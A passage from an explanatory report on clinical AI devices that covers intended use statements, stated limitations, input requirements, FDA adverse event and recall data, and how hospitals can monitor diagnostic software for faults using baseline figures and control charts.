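The roles are easy to confuse because their mix varies by disease. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage tools, while the 14 for breast cancer covered triage, detection, diagnosis, and detection and diagnosis combined. A radiologist who reads both brain scans and mammograms may therefore have to interpret the absence of a mark in two different ways.

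### Stroke triage

In April 2022, the FDA wrote to health care providers because information from real-world use suggested that some of them might not know the intended use of their stroke software. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, concerned triage tools that look for a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries, a common cause of stroke. The FDA reminded providers that these tools only prioritise scans for review. An artery may be blocked even if the software has not flagged the scan, and an imaging physician still has to interpret every scan. The FDA warned that other uses could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death, although it described no cases.

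Some of these devices do not cover all the arteries in the brain, so FDA's letter also advised providers to find out which vessels the manufacturer had designed and tested their device for. If the labelling did not make this clear, they were to ask the manufacturer.

The American College of Radiology (2023) suggests that the misunderstanding arises because results commonly reach doctors on their phones, through apps from the same manufacturers, with "minimal to no warning" that they are for triage only. A doctor deciding on treatment may therefore see the result before a radiologist has looked at the scan, particularly where no expert is available to interpret the scan in real time.

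In July 2023, FDA updated the letter to cite a new study it had funded, and left its recommendations unchanged. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (Kunst and colleagues, 2023) compared the performance of two cleared devices, one at each of two stroke centres, with the figures in their instructions for use. The researchers used consecutive CT angiograms (scans that show the arteries) from patients with suspected stroke, and treated the original radiology report as the right answer.

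The results depend heavily on which arteries one counts. The internal carotid artery brings blood to the brain, and the middle cerebral artery continues from it. The first stretch of the middle cerebral artery is called M1, and the branches it then divides into are called M2.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 704 | 642 |
| Scans with no result from the software | 79 | 20 |
| Arteries in the manufacturer's claim | Internal carotid (inside the skull) and middle cerebral | Not specified |
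| Claimed sensitivity and specificity | 97% and 95.6% | 87.8% and 89.6% |
| Measured sensitivity and specificity, internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% and 91.9% | 90.7% and 97.9% |
| Measured sensitivity with M2 added | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Measured sensitivity for all proximal arteries | 59.9% | 59.4% |

At hospital A, the device fell short of its claimed sensitivity whether or not "middle cerebral artery" includes M2. It found 85.3% of the blockages in the internal carotid artery and M1, almost 12 percentage points below the claim, and only 68.5% with M2 included. The American College of Radiology describes both devices' sensitivity in the larger vessels as similar to the manufacturers' figures, which is fair for hospital B but overstates the device's performance at hospital A.

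Whether the device fell short at hospital B depends on which arteries are counted, and the manufacturer's claim does not specify them. The device did better than claimed on the internal carotid artery and M1, worse when M2 was included, and far worse when all the proximal arteries were included. A radiologist there who noticed several missed blockages in M2 could not have told from the claim whether the device was failing or did not cover those branches.

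The study covers only two hospitals, and radiology reports can be wrong. The patients may also have differed from those in the manufacturers' tests, which could explain part of the shortfall at hospital A. But sensitivity fell from M1 to M2 at both hospitals, and *Performance of An Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection*, a later single-centre study of a commercial algorithm, found a similar fall. It included 616 patients with a blocked vessel. Sensitivity was 91% for large vessels at the front of the brain, 74% when M2 was included, and 65% when all medium-sized vessels were. Specificity stayed at 93%, so a team that judged the software by its false alarms would not have noticed the missed blockages.

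At hospital A, one scan in nine produced no result at all, so scans without a result can be common.

Products also cover different arteries. Methinks CTA Stroke detects blockages as far as M2, according to a company statement in Practical Neurology's *FDA Clears AI Software Tool for Automated Detection of LVOs* (2025). A missed M2 blockage is therefore an error by that tool, but it may be outside another tool's scope.

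These problems don't justify giving up such tools. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions* cites a randomised trial in which AI detection of these blockages was associated with shorter delays before treatment. That benefit comes from the scans the tool flags, while the danger FDA described comes mostly from what doctors conclude about the scans it doesn't flag.

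### A risk score for the wrong decision

Clinicians can also use a tool for the right disease and organ but the wrong decision. The Dutch tool INFLUENCE estimates the risk of breast cancer coming back. The Dutch guideline recommends yearly mammograms and physical examinations for five years after curative treatment, with few exceptions for individual women. The developers wanted to fit this follow-up to each woman's risk, according to *Improved risk estimation of locoregional recurrence, secondary contralateral tumors and distant metastases* (Völkel, Hueting and colleagues, 2021). The tool is therefore meant for planning the follow-up of women who have already had their treatment.

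Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, cite INFLUENCE as an example of misuse. They write that a study applied it to decisions about primary therapy (a patient's first treatment) and that this led to inadequate recommendations. There is little evidence of actual misuse. Judging by its title, the study they cite is a scoping review of web-based tools for treatment decisions, so the reviewers may only have put INFLUENCE in the wrong category. Mingels and colleagues do not describe a patient who received the wrong treatment. For the inadequate recommendations they cite a separate publication by several of the tool's developers, so the complaint appears to come from the developers themselves.

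An accurate estimate of recurrence risk is a poor guide to treatment. Suppose that chemotherapy halves the risk, and that doctors give it to women who would otherwise have a 20% risk but not to women who have a 6% risk. The records will then show recurrence in 10% of the women who had chemotherapy and 6% of those who did not. A model trained on these records can give the right risk for women in both groups, which is enough to plan their follow-up. But a doctor who entered a new patient twice, once with chemotherapy and once without, might conclude that chemotherapy would raise the patient's risk.

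Developers can reduce this problem by including tumour size and other characteristics in the model, but they cannot include everything the doctors saw. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls the dangers of basing treatment decisions on prediction models "causal blind spots".

The doctor would see nothing wrong on the screen, because the output is an ordinary percentage and the software has calculated it correctly. Either of two elements of the intended use statement would prevent the mistake. The first is the patient population, which is women who have completed curative treatment. A surgeon can tell at once that a newly diagnosed patient is not one of them. The second is the operating principle, which includes the purpose of the output, in this case deciding how often to see the patient again.

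### A statement rewritten

One intended use statement in the audit by van Leeuwen and colleagues reads, in full, "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". It contains only one of the six elements, the operating principle. The version below has all six, and everything in italics is invented.

> Artificial intelligence software for prioritization of *frontal chest* radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities *that suggest a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The patients are adults aged 18 or over with new chest pain or breathlessness. The users are radiologists, and emergency physicians with training in reading chest radiographs. They use the software in hospital emergency departments, on images from fixed digital X-ray machines. The software moves suspicious radiographs up the reading queue and outlines the suspected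 area. A radiologist reads every radiograph, and one without a flag may still show a pneumothorax.*

A doctor whose tool missed a broken rib can see from the new statement that ribs are outside the tool's scope, whereas with the original the doctor would not have known whether to complain. A radiograph from a portable machine in intensive care is also out of scope, because neither the machine nor the department matches the statement. Detecting a pneumothorax in a breathless adult in the emergency department is within scope, so repeated misses there would be worth reporting.

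Both the original statement and the rewritten one combine prioritisation with marking abnormalities. US regulation on triage software does not allow such a device to mark a location in the image, so the manufacturer would have to drop the outline or seek clearance for a different type of device.

A real manufacturer would need evidence for each of these sentences. The MHRA suggests asking whether a trial could show that the device does what the statement claims. If not, the statement is probably unsuitable. "Emphasis of abnormalities" fails this check because no trial could cover every abnormality that a radiograph can show.

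### The objection from off-label use

Another of MHRA's invented cases shows how requiring a precise intended use statement can delay a product and restrict its use. A company makes software to help general practitioners detect gall bladder cancer by ultrasound, and wants to offer it for adults aged 18 to 70. But its data come from a single specialist centre with one type of ultrasound system, and most of the patients were women aged between 43 and 79. The company has to test the software with general practitioners and limit the statement to patients aged 45 to 75. Authorisation comes after a two-year delay, with a further study planned for patients aged 18 to 45.

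A doctor with a patient of 44 might reasonably object to this. Nothing in the case suggests that the software doesn't work at that age, and doctors often use medical products off-label (outside their labelling) when they judge that the patient will benefit. Similarly, one of the eight clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues said that some people in their sixties function like people over 80, while some aged 72 are fitter than their age suggests. This clinician wanted doctors to make that judgement themselves.

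A narrow intended use statement limits what the manufacturer may claim, but doctors remain free to use the device in other ways. US law accommodates this off-label use. Under the proviso in 21 CFR 801.4, a company is not regarded as intending an unapproved use solely because it knows that health care providers use its device that way.

Some of the AI experts in the same interviews thought it safest for software to enforce the statement by blocking predictions for patients outside its scope, but the clinicians were divided. In February 2026, MHRA held a workshop on products based on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is not a statement of MHRA policy, reports that participants wanted technical barriers against off-label use because they thought simple disclaimers offered too little protection. They also recognised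 that strong barriers might make regulated products less attractive than general-purpose AI models that have none. The objection from off-label practice is a good one against such barriers, at least where the user is a doctor who has examined the patient.

This argument is much weaker against precise wording, because legitimate off-label use depends on knowing what the label covers. A doctor who runs the gall bladder software on a patient of 44, outside the labelled age range, knows that the stated performance may not hold, can check the result with extra care, and won't take one wrong answer as a sign that the software is broken. If the statement said only "adults", the same doctor would unknowingly rely on untested performance.

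Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that radiologists may have to pay damages if misuse of an AI product harms a patient. A manufacturer could therefore protect itself by stating a narrower intended use than its evidence requires, and leave doctors to bear the risk of using the product on excluded patients. Manufacturers would find this harder to do unnoticed if they had to give the reason for each exclusion. Doctors would also benefit from knowing the reason, because they should view a group in which the software performed badly quite differently from one in which nobody has tested it.

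## Stated limitations and input requirements

Even a precise intended use statement covers some patients and scans on which the tool performs poorly. For example, a stroke tool intended for adults may miss more strokes in adults who moved during the scan, even though they fall within its intended use. Limitations are known conditions, like this one, in which a device performs worse, has not been tested, or cannot provide the information the clinician wants from it.

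In its draft guidance, FDA recommends that the labelling describe all known limitations of the device and of the model inside it. The final version is on the B-list of FDA's guidance agenda, so manufacturers may wait some time for it.

### Limitations, warnings and disclaimers

Instructions for use traditionally sort their cautions by severity. The table gives the usual meaning of each category, with invented examples for a device that records a patient's heart rhythm at home.

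| Statement | What it tells the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindication | Do not use the device here, because the risk clearly outweighs any benefit | Do not use if you have a pacemaker |
| Warning | There is a serious hazard | The device does not detect heart attacks. If you have chest pain, call an ambulance |
| Precaution | Take special care | Keep still while recording |
| Limitation | The device is less reliable, untested or uninformative here | The software misses more irregular rhythms when the heart beats faster than 120 times a minute |
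| Disclaimer | The manufacturer disowns a use or a responsibility | The manufacturer is not liable for medical decisions based on the results |

According to FDA, a limitation can belong in the labelling even if it is too minor for a contraindication, warning or precaution. Its example is a model whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. If the model suggests that form as the diagnosis, the doctor may benefit from knowing that the training data included so few such patients.

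The categories overlap. The statement that the device does not detect heart attacks is a limitation, but it is also a warning, because a patient who relies on the device could die. For a clinician who suspects a fault, the severity of a statement matters less than whether it gives a condition to compare with the case at hand. Disclaimers give no such condition, and contraindications give one but often leave out what goes wrong. A doctor who reads only "do not use with a pacemaker" can't tell whether using the device would endanger the patient or make the recording less accurate.

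### Where limitations come from

A model may do worse on patients who were rare or missing in its training data. FDA treats this as a source of AI bias, a tendency to produce incorrect results in a systematic but sometimes unforeseeable way. Data from other countries can have the same effect, because the patients, the practice of medicine and the standard of care may all differ. A manufacturer with no data on a group usually can't predict whether its tool will miss more disease in that group or raise more false alarms, but it can still tell clinicians which group was missing.

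When a disease has a rare presentation, the data may include many cases of the disease but very few of that presentation. Overall accuracy is then a poor guide to how well the tool detects it, and so is a perfect score on the few cases available. Suppose a manufacturer's test included five patients with an unusual type of bleed, and the tool found all five. A tool that finds only 55% of such bleeds would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finding all five.

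Gaps in a system's data can cause many errors. One Biomerieux product identifies microbes from patients' specimens by comparing test results with known profiles. Babic and colleagues studied 943 reports on AI devices, and 319 of them were about this product. Most of the 319 were about misidentified microbes, and many of these errors appear to come from gaps in the system's knowledge base. A laboratory that knew which species were missing from the knowledge base would know which identifications to confirm by another method.

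An input can be poor in quality or incompatible with the model. Any radiologist will notice a poor image, such as a scan with part of the head cut off, but an incompatible image can look perfect. A model can learn features that are peculiar to one make of scanner and have little to do with anatomy or disease, so it may make errors on a sharp image from another make. Radiologists need a list of compatible scanners to recognise this problem.

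Other errors come from confounding, in which something irrelevant accompanies the disease in the training data. FDA's example is a ruler in photographs of melanoma. If doctors mostly used rulers when photographing melanomas, the model may treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. It would then raise false alarms on harmless moles next to a ruler, and might miss melanomas without one. If the test photographs have the same flaw, the model will still score well, and the manufacturer may never discover the problem. A model can also mistake a finding for the disease because the two look alike. On a CT scan, for instance, a calcium deposit can look as white as fresh blood.

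Finally, users may ask a question that the model was not built to answer. Five people in FDA's database of device reports used a home heart-rhythm recorder during a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". One delayed going to hospital because of it. The device looks for irregular rhythms, and the manufacturer pointed out that the rhythm can be normal during a heart attack, so the result may have been correct each time. The labelling stated that the device does not detect heart attacks, but the users took "normal" to mean that nothing was wrong with their hearts.

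### The five parts of a usable limitation

To recognise what Kale and colleagues call a failure mode, clinicians need to know what condition triggers it and what it looks like. A stated limitation that helps them detect errors has five parts: the condition, the direction of the error, its size (if measured), a sign the clinician can see, and what to do.

The AI experts interviewed by Mingels and colleagues complained that people often fill in the limitations section too vaguely. An invented example, for a triage tool that looks for brain bleeds, is "Performance may be affected by suboptimal image quality." This names a loose condition that a radiologist could apply to almost any scan. With all five parts, the statement might read as follows (the figures are also invented).

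> If the patient moved during the scan, the software misses more bleeds. In testing, it flagged 42 of 60 bleeds (70%) on scans with visible movement and 261 of 300 (87%) on other scans. False alarms were no more common on scans with movement. Movement shows as a doubled outline of the skull or as streaks across the brain. Clinicians should read such a scan as soon as it arrives, whether or not the software has flagged it.

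Radiologists can tell which results to distrust if they know whether blur makes the software miss findings or raise false alarms. Here it causes missed findings, so on a blurred scan the absence of a flag is less reliable than usual, but a flag is as reliable as it normally would be. If blur caused more false alarms instead, the flags would be the less reliable result.

Knowing the size of a known weakness helps the radiologist tell it from a fault. Suppose the software has missed five of the last ten bleeds. If all ten patients had moved, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about one time in seven. If none had moved, it would do so only about one time in 190, and the radiologist would have good reason to report the software. These figures are uncertain, because a result of 42 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 58% and 80%. If there were only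 six blurred scans, the manufacturer would do better to give the raw count rather than a percentage.

The warning sign has to be visible to the person who acts on the result. A radiologist can see a doubled skull in the image, but an emergency doctor with only a phone alert cannot and would need someone else to pass on the warning. Sometimes the sign is in the output itself. In FDA's example of the rare presentation, it is the model's suggestion of that diagnosis. Even if nobody knows how often the suggestion is wrong, or in which direction, the doctor still knows when to order another test.

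"Read the scan as soon as it arrives" tells the doctor what to do, and a hospital can check whether its staff have time for it. Advice to "use clinical judgement" adds nothing, because the doctor was going to do that anyway.

Developers will struggle to write all this alone. One AI expert interviewed by Mingels and colleagues said that a developer without much clinical background finds it very difficult to judge what is critical and what to report. The experts wanted people from several disciplines to write the limitations together, and thought that prototype tests and practice sessions could reveal how users might misuse a model. A radiographer watching such a session might well supply the detail about the doubled outline of the skull.

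### Input requirements

An input requirement is often a limitation written as an instruction. "Use slices no thicker than 5 mm" implies that something goes wrong with thicker slices, but clinicians can't tell from it whether the software rejects them, misses more disease or raises more false alarms. The five parts apply here too. The table covers four common conditions and omits the size of the error because it depends on the product.

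| Condition | Likely error | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner or protocol is not on the list | Unknown until someone tests it | Often none in the image, but the scan's file records the make and settings | Ask the manufacturer, or test the software on local scans first |
| A laboratory value is missing | A score that is too low, if the software assumes a normal value | A blank or an old date beside the value | Get the value, or judge the patient without the score |
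| A field means different things in two systems | Either direction, in the patients for whom the meanings differ | Usually none on the ward | Compare the definitions before installation |
| No usable input arrives | No result, which staff may take for a negative one | An error message, if the software gives one | Treat the case as unanalysed |

For tools that take data from another device, such as an X-ray machine, FDA recommends that the labelling list the compatible devices or give a specification for them, along with the acceptable protocols. A list is easier for a radiologist to check, but a specification can cover scanners that came out after the software. Someone with technical knowledge has to compare the specification with the new machine.

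People prepare many of the inputs, and FDA recommends giving them instructions and describing the skills they need. Two events in FDA's database show why. In one, a user replaced the manufacturer's settings on an ultrasound machine, and the scan did not show a serious leak in a heart valve. The patient was treated late and died, though nobody could establish how much the delay contributed. In the other, radiotherapy software miscalculated a dose because the patient lay on a couch that nobody had validated for use with the software. A doctor who saw only the scan or the treatment plan would probably not have noticed the problem.

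Missing data can stop a tool from producing an output, and for such tools FDA recommends that the labelling explain the effect on performance. A tool that produces an output anyway may be more dangerous. Suppose a deterioration score uses blood lactate, which often rises in severe illness, but the ward has not measured it. If the software substitutes a typical value, a very ill patient will get a reassuring score. The labelling should explain what the tool substitutes and which way this tends to move the score, and the screen could mark the score as incomplete.

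Two systems can also use the same name for different things. In FDA's example, a hospital and a manufacturer both have a field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report about themselves. This could matter for a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre, which by the usual thresholds is slightly low for a man and normal for a woman. A model that has learned this difference will give some transgender patients a different result depending on which definition the hospital uses. Doctors may not notice the error, because it affects few patients and the field has the name they expect.

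Hospitals need the manufacturer's definitions most for fields like "sex", where a wrong value looks plausible. A mismatch in units is easier to catch. A normal blood glucose is about 5 in millimoles per litre and about 90 in milligrams per decilitre. If a hospital sends a value of 5 to a model that expects milligrams per decilitre, the model will calculate as if a healthy patient were close to death, and a nurse will probably notice.

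### Input and use problems in reports to FDA

Reports to the FDA give some idea of what goes wrong with inputs in practice. *From model failure to system harm*, a September 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices as evidence that such devices contribute to real adverse events. The review also cautions that such reports cannot be used to estimate reliably how often these events occur.

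The analysts took 508 devices from published lists of AI products and searched the FDA's database for reports from January 2015 to October 2021. They kept only devices whose FDA documents or marketing material mentioned AI or machine learning, which left 25. Two investigators independently classified each report by its consequence and its main cause, then agreed on a final classification, with a third investigator to resolve disputes. Manufacturers had submitted 241 of the 266 reports.

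Problems with data input to the device contributed to 218 of the 266 reported events (82%). In 203 of these, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical faults such as a scanner arm that moved by itself. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Clinicians can notice a moving scanner arm without a label, so the 82% figure is not strong evidence for better statements of input requirements.

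The device acquired flawed data, such as an image with a part cut off, in only 15 of the 218 events. User actions, such as choosing the wrong settings or positioning the patient badly, caused another 11. Better information about inputs might have helped in these 26 events, almost the same number as the 25 caused mainly by an algorithm error.

Problems with how people used the devices made up 18 events (7%), and 10 of these harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems. The risk of harm was therefore about four times as high for use problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Eleven of the 18 involved the user's settings or positioning. In the other seven, which include the five heart attacks, someone used the device against its instructions.

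Part of this difference may come from the reporting rules. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that did no harm if it could cause serious harm if it happened again. A harmless mistake by a user is usually not a malfunction, and few people would think to report it, so the use problems in the database are likely to be the more harmful ones. The fourfold figure applies to reported events, and the true ratio could be considerably lower.

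In 11 events, users caught a problem before it did harm. Some recognised that the software had calculated an overdose of insulin or radiation, presumably because they had some idea of what a reasonable dose would be. Errors are harder to recognise when the output is a risk score for which the user has no estimate of their own.

Findings from a newer and larger set of reports differ, partly because the set includes different products. Of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied, 594 involved just two products, the microbe system and the Dario blood glucose monitor (275 reports). The earlier analysts had left out blood glucose meters because they found no evidence in the FDA documents that the meters used machine learning. Babic and colleagues found that many of the Dario reports marked as malfunctions were due to user error. In one case, the user had put in an expired cartridge of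 test strips, which is a failure to meet an input requirement.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined FDA's reports with safety notices from 18 European countries to study recalls among 903 devices that FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices. These included 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem and 31 of the other 872. A usage problem meant that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected.

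After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with a usage problem had a recall rate about 3.3 times as high as those without, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the true effect could be anywhere from none to very large. The link is also partly circular, because the European notices announce manufacturers' corrective actions, and a manufacturer correcting a device in Europe may well be recalling it in the US for the same reason. Ren and colleagues suggest that usage problems may arise when hospitals use a device in settings unlike the original ones. This is plausible and would support stating limitations more clearly, but the study did not test it.

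Another study of recalls points more towards the devices themselves. Of the 950 devices it covered, 60 had 182 recall events between them, and MedTech Dive reported that the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. The two findings are compatible, because the way someone uses a device can cause a wrong measurement.

These studies cannot include errors that nobody noticed. If an unlisted scanner slightly lowers a tool's sensitivity, no single event stands out to be reported. The small number of reports about flawed data is therefore weak evidence that such data rarely cause errors.

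### Failures that nobody has foreseen

Manufacturers can state only the limitations they know about. When American hospitals began to admit patients with COVID-19, alerts from a model for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) more than doubled within weeks. The virus made it hard for the algorithm to recognise bacterial sepsis, a problem that no label from 2019 could have warned about.

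FDA asks companies to declare "known" limitations, which gives them an incentive to test less, because a company that tests less has fewer limitations to declare. Even an honest company will not list a confounder that is present in both the training and the test data, because testing on that data will not reveal it.

But a manufacturer can list the conditions it has not tested, even if it can't predict how the system would perform under them. It knows which scanners, age groups and types of disease were in its data, and the FDA recommends that the labelling describe the data's sources, sample size and demographic make-up. A clinician can then treat everything else as untested. A complete list of untested conditions would be endless, so the manufacturer should prioritise features that vary among the hospitals it sells to and their patients.

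A manufacturer can also describe a type of failure without knowing every cause. The sepsis model's manufacturer could have warned on the label that other illnesses with fever and a fast heart rate may raise the score. Doctors in spring 2020 would then have had a likely explanation for the extra alerts, although they would still have needed another way to identify the patients with bacterial sepsis.

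Some failures will be discovered only after the product goes on sale. If a hospital notices that several missed cases have something in common, it can tell the manufacturer, which can investigate and add the condition to the stated limitations. This does not help the first patients affected, because a label can include only the limitations already known.

### Lists that are too long

Manufacturers may also list too many limitations. A long list protects a company, which can point to the relevant warning after an accident, but it hides the two or three items that matter most. In one of the reports to the FDA, a buyer of the heart-rhythm recorder complained that the labelling should have made a warning about pacemakers more prominent. Clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues expected their peers to skip disclaimers, or to forget them by the time they used the model.

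Manufacturers currently seem to report too little about their devices more often than too much. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices. Manufacturers reported potential risks to health for only 42 of them, and mentioned algorithmic errors for 29. The full instructions for use may contain more information.

The five-part form should shorten a defensive list of limitations, because many of the items would not fit it. A manufacturer that cannot name the condition in which "results may vary" has no limitation to declare, and can delete the sentence or move it to the legal notices.

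The order of the remaining items also matters. A manufacturer can work out a rough order from how often each condition occurs and how much it worsens the tool's performance. In the invented example, movement lowers sensitivity by 17 percentage points. If 5% of patients with a bleed move during the scan, this adds eight or nine missed bleeds per 1,000. If sensitivity falls by 50 points on a type of bleed that occurs once in 1,000 cases, this adds one miss per 2,000. Movement should come first in the list unless the rare bleed is far more dangerous or much harder for a radiologist to see.

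### Software that rejects unsuitable inputs

Both objections are weaker if the software checks its own inputs. A radiologist does not have to remember the maximum slice thickness if the tool rejects thicker slices and displays the reason.

The simplest checks compare the information stored with a scan, such as the patient's age, the make of scanner and the slice thickness, with the manufacturer's requirements. They are reliable if that information is present and correct. Other checks examine the image itself for blur or missing parts. The most advanced ones estimate how far an input differs from the training data, so they offer some protection against conditions that nobody thought to list. However, a scan may look unusual because the patient has an unusual disease, and the software could then decline to analyse the scan of someone who needs urgent attention.

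Input checks also make errors. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 scans are unsuitable, and a check catches 90% of these but also rejects 5% of the good scans. It will correctly reject 27 scans and wrongly reject about 49. Nearly two-thirds of the rejections will be mistakes, and staff may learn to ignore the rejection message. The check will also miss three unsuitable scans, and a radiologist may trust those results more because the software accepted the scans.

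Hospital figures on how well such checks work are hard to find. In the stroke study by Kunst and colleagues, one device produced no result for 11% of scans and the other for 3%, which gives some idea of how often this may happen. But a missing result can come from a deliberate rejection, a lost connection or a crash, and a radiologist would respond differently to each. A manufacturer could help by publishing the share of unsuitable inputs that its check catches and the share of good ones that it rejects, as it does for the tool's detection of disease.

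Some problems will get past any check of this kind. The value "female" is valid under both definitions of sex, so the software will not reject it. A photograph of a mole beside a ruler will also pass, because it resembles the training data that caused the problem.

Software can also warn the doctor instead of refusing the input, but some of the clinicians Mingels and colleagues interviewed worried that staff would tire of pop-up messages. Refusal is hardest to justify for requirements such as age, which a doctor may have good reason to overrule, and much easier to justify for a corrupted image, because the doctor's knowledge of the patient does not help the software read the scan. A sensible design would refuse unreadable inputs, let a doctor override the age limit, and mark any result from an override as outside the tested range. In either case, the reading queue should show that the software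 did not analyse the scan normally, so that nobody mistakes the lack of a flag for a negative result.

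## Performance figures that separate a fault from an expected error

The tool can misread a scan that has passed every input check. Whether the misreading suggests a fault depends on how often the tool errs when it is working normally, so clinicians need baseline figures for its performance. Without them, a radiologist who sees the tool miss two bleeds in a week can only guess whether it is malfunctioning.

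### What a baseline contains

Sensitivity and specificity are the core of a baseline. Each needs a confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the test result, and FDA recommends one for every performance estimate in the labelling. For example, a manufacturer might report a sensitivity of 90%. If the tool found 270 of 300 diseased cases, its true sensitivity probably lies between 86% and 93%, and a hospital that measures 78% over many cases has good reason to complain to the manufacturer. If the tool found 36 of 40, the range is 77% to 96%, and 78% may be its true sensitivity.

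An overall figure can make a working tool look faulty on particular equipment. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software on the records of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The software flagged 6.5% of the women for recall, but on one manufacturer's machines the rate was 6.3% for an older model and 10.9% for a newer one. A clinic with the newer machines that knew only the overall rate might well think the software had gone wrong. The FDA's draft guidance recommends reporting results separately by type of patient, site and equipment.

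Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the operating point, or alert threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined nine studies and found a sensitivity of 73.3% with a specificity of 92.4%. Three of the studies matched the threshold to a human reader's specificity, and four used the supplier's or the model's own. The other two chose the threshold that worked best on the test data, which makes the software look more accurate than it is. Hospitals don't run their software at a mixture of thresholds, so they could not use the combined figures as a baseline.

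Suppliers often quote the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but clinicians can't use it to work out how many alerts or misses to expect.

They can work this out from the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence, which is the share of cases that have the disease:

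> Alert rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)
>
> Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ alert rate

A manufacturer can supply the sensitivity and specificity, but prevalence varies between hospitals. Someone at each hospital therefore has to calculate, and tell staff, how many alerts to expect and what share of them should be correct.

### A thousand scans a month

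Suppose a hospital runs a triage tool on 1,000 scans a month, of which 40 show the disease. The manufacturer states that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and ten radiologists share the reading equally. The table compares a normal month with two in which the tool gets worse and a third in which the tool stays the same but the disease becomes rarer.

| | Normal month | Specificity falls to 80% | Sensitivity falls to 75% | Prevalence falls to 1% |
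|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with the disease | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 36 | 36 | 30 | 9 |
| False alarms | 96 | 192 | 96 | 99 |
| All flags | 132 | 228 | 126 | 108 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 16% | 24% | 8% |
| Missed cases | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

Staff will notice the fall in specificity. Monthly flags rise from 132 to 228, whereas chance alone would keep them between about 111 and 153 in 19 months out of 20. Each radiologist's false alarms rise from about 10 a month to 19, and somebody will probably complain before anyone checks the figures.

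The fall in sensitivity is more dangerous and much harder to see. The tool misses six more patients a month, but monthly flags drop only from 132 to 126, which is well within chance variation. The drop is small because most flags are false alarms, and their number has not changed. A manager who watched only the total would need about a year of counts to tell the drop from chance, even if nothing else changed.

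The radiologists see the individual misses because they read every scan, but each now meets about one a month instead of 0.4. In a typical month before the fall, about three of the ten saw at least one miss, and now about six do. A radiologist who kept a tally for six months would count about six misses, where two or three were normal. Without a fault, a tally that high would occur about one time in 28, so it would be decent evidence of a fault, but by then the tool would have missed about 36 more cases than it should have.

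In the last column, the share of correct flags drops from 27% to 8% although the tool is as good as before. This could happen if the hospital extended it from emergency patients to routine outpatients. The loss of specificity caused a smaller drop, so radiologists who judge the tool by how often its flags are right would worry more about the harmless change than the real fault. They can tell the two apart by the number of flags, which goes down when the disease becomes rarer and up when specificity falls.

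A change in the patients can also hide a fault. If specificity fell to 80% just as prevalence rose to 77 cases per 1,000 scans, the share of correct flags would still be 27%. In practice, new patients may also be easier or harder to diagnose, which would change sensitivity and specificity too.

A radiologist working alone can therefore notice very frequent false alarms, a tool that has stopped flagging anything, or a single absurd mistake. A moderate loss of sensitivity shows up only when someone combines the cases of all ten radiologists.

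### Adding up the cases

In principle, a hospital can count a triage tool's misses with little extra work, because a radiologist reports every scan and the hospital can compare each final report with the tool's flag. In the example, where the tool usually misses four cases a month, chance alone would produce ten or more misses in only about one month in 200.

A control chart makes this check routine. The hospital plots the count every month against limits, usually set three standard deviations either side of the average. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a count outside these limits. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes the method as borrowed from manufacturing. In the example, the upper limit is just below ten misses. Once sensitivity has fallen to 75%, the count crosses that limit in 56% of months, so the fault will usually show up within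 two months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds each small deviation to the ones before it, so a slight but persistent change eventually crosses a limit.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried CUSUM charts on two commercial chest X-ray tools at two NHS trusts. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform. For each finding, such as a mass or a calcified artery, a statistical model used the patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the tool was to report it. The chart kept a running total of the differences between these estimates and what the tool reported, and signalled if the odds of a positive result seemed to have doubled or halved.

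On 898 old X-rays from the first trust, the charts signalled for four findings. One tool reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two features of the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the middle of the chest than expected. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because the researchers ran many charts without correcting for their number. There are no such results from the second trust because the platform had kept the raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract them after that.

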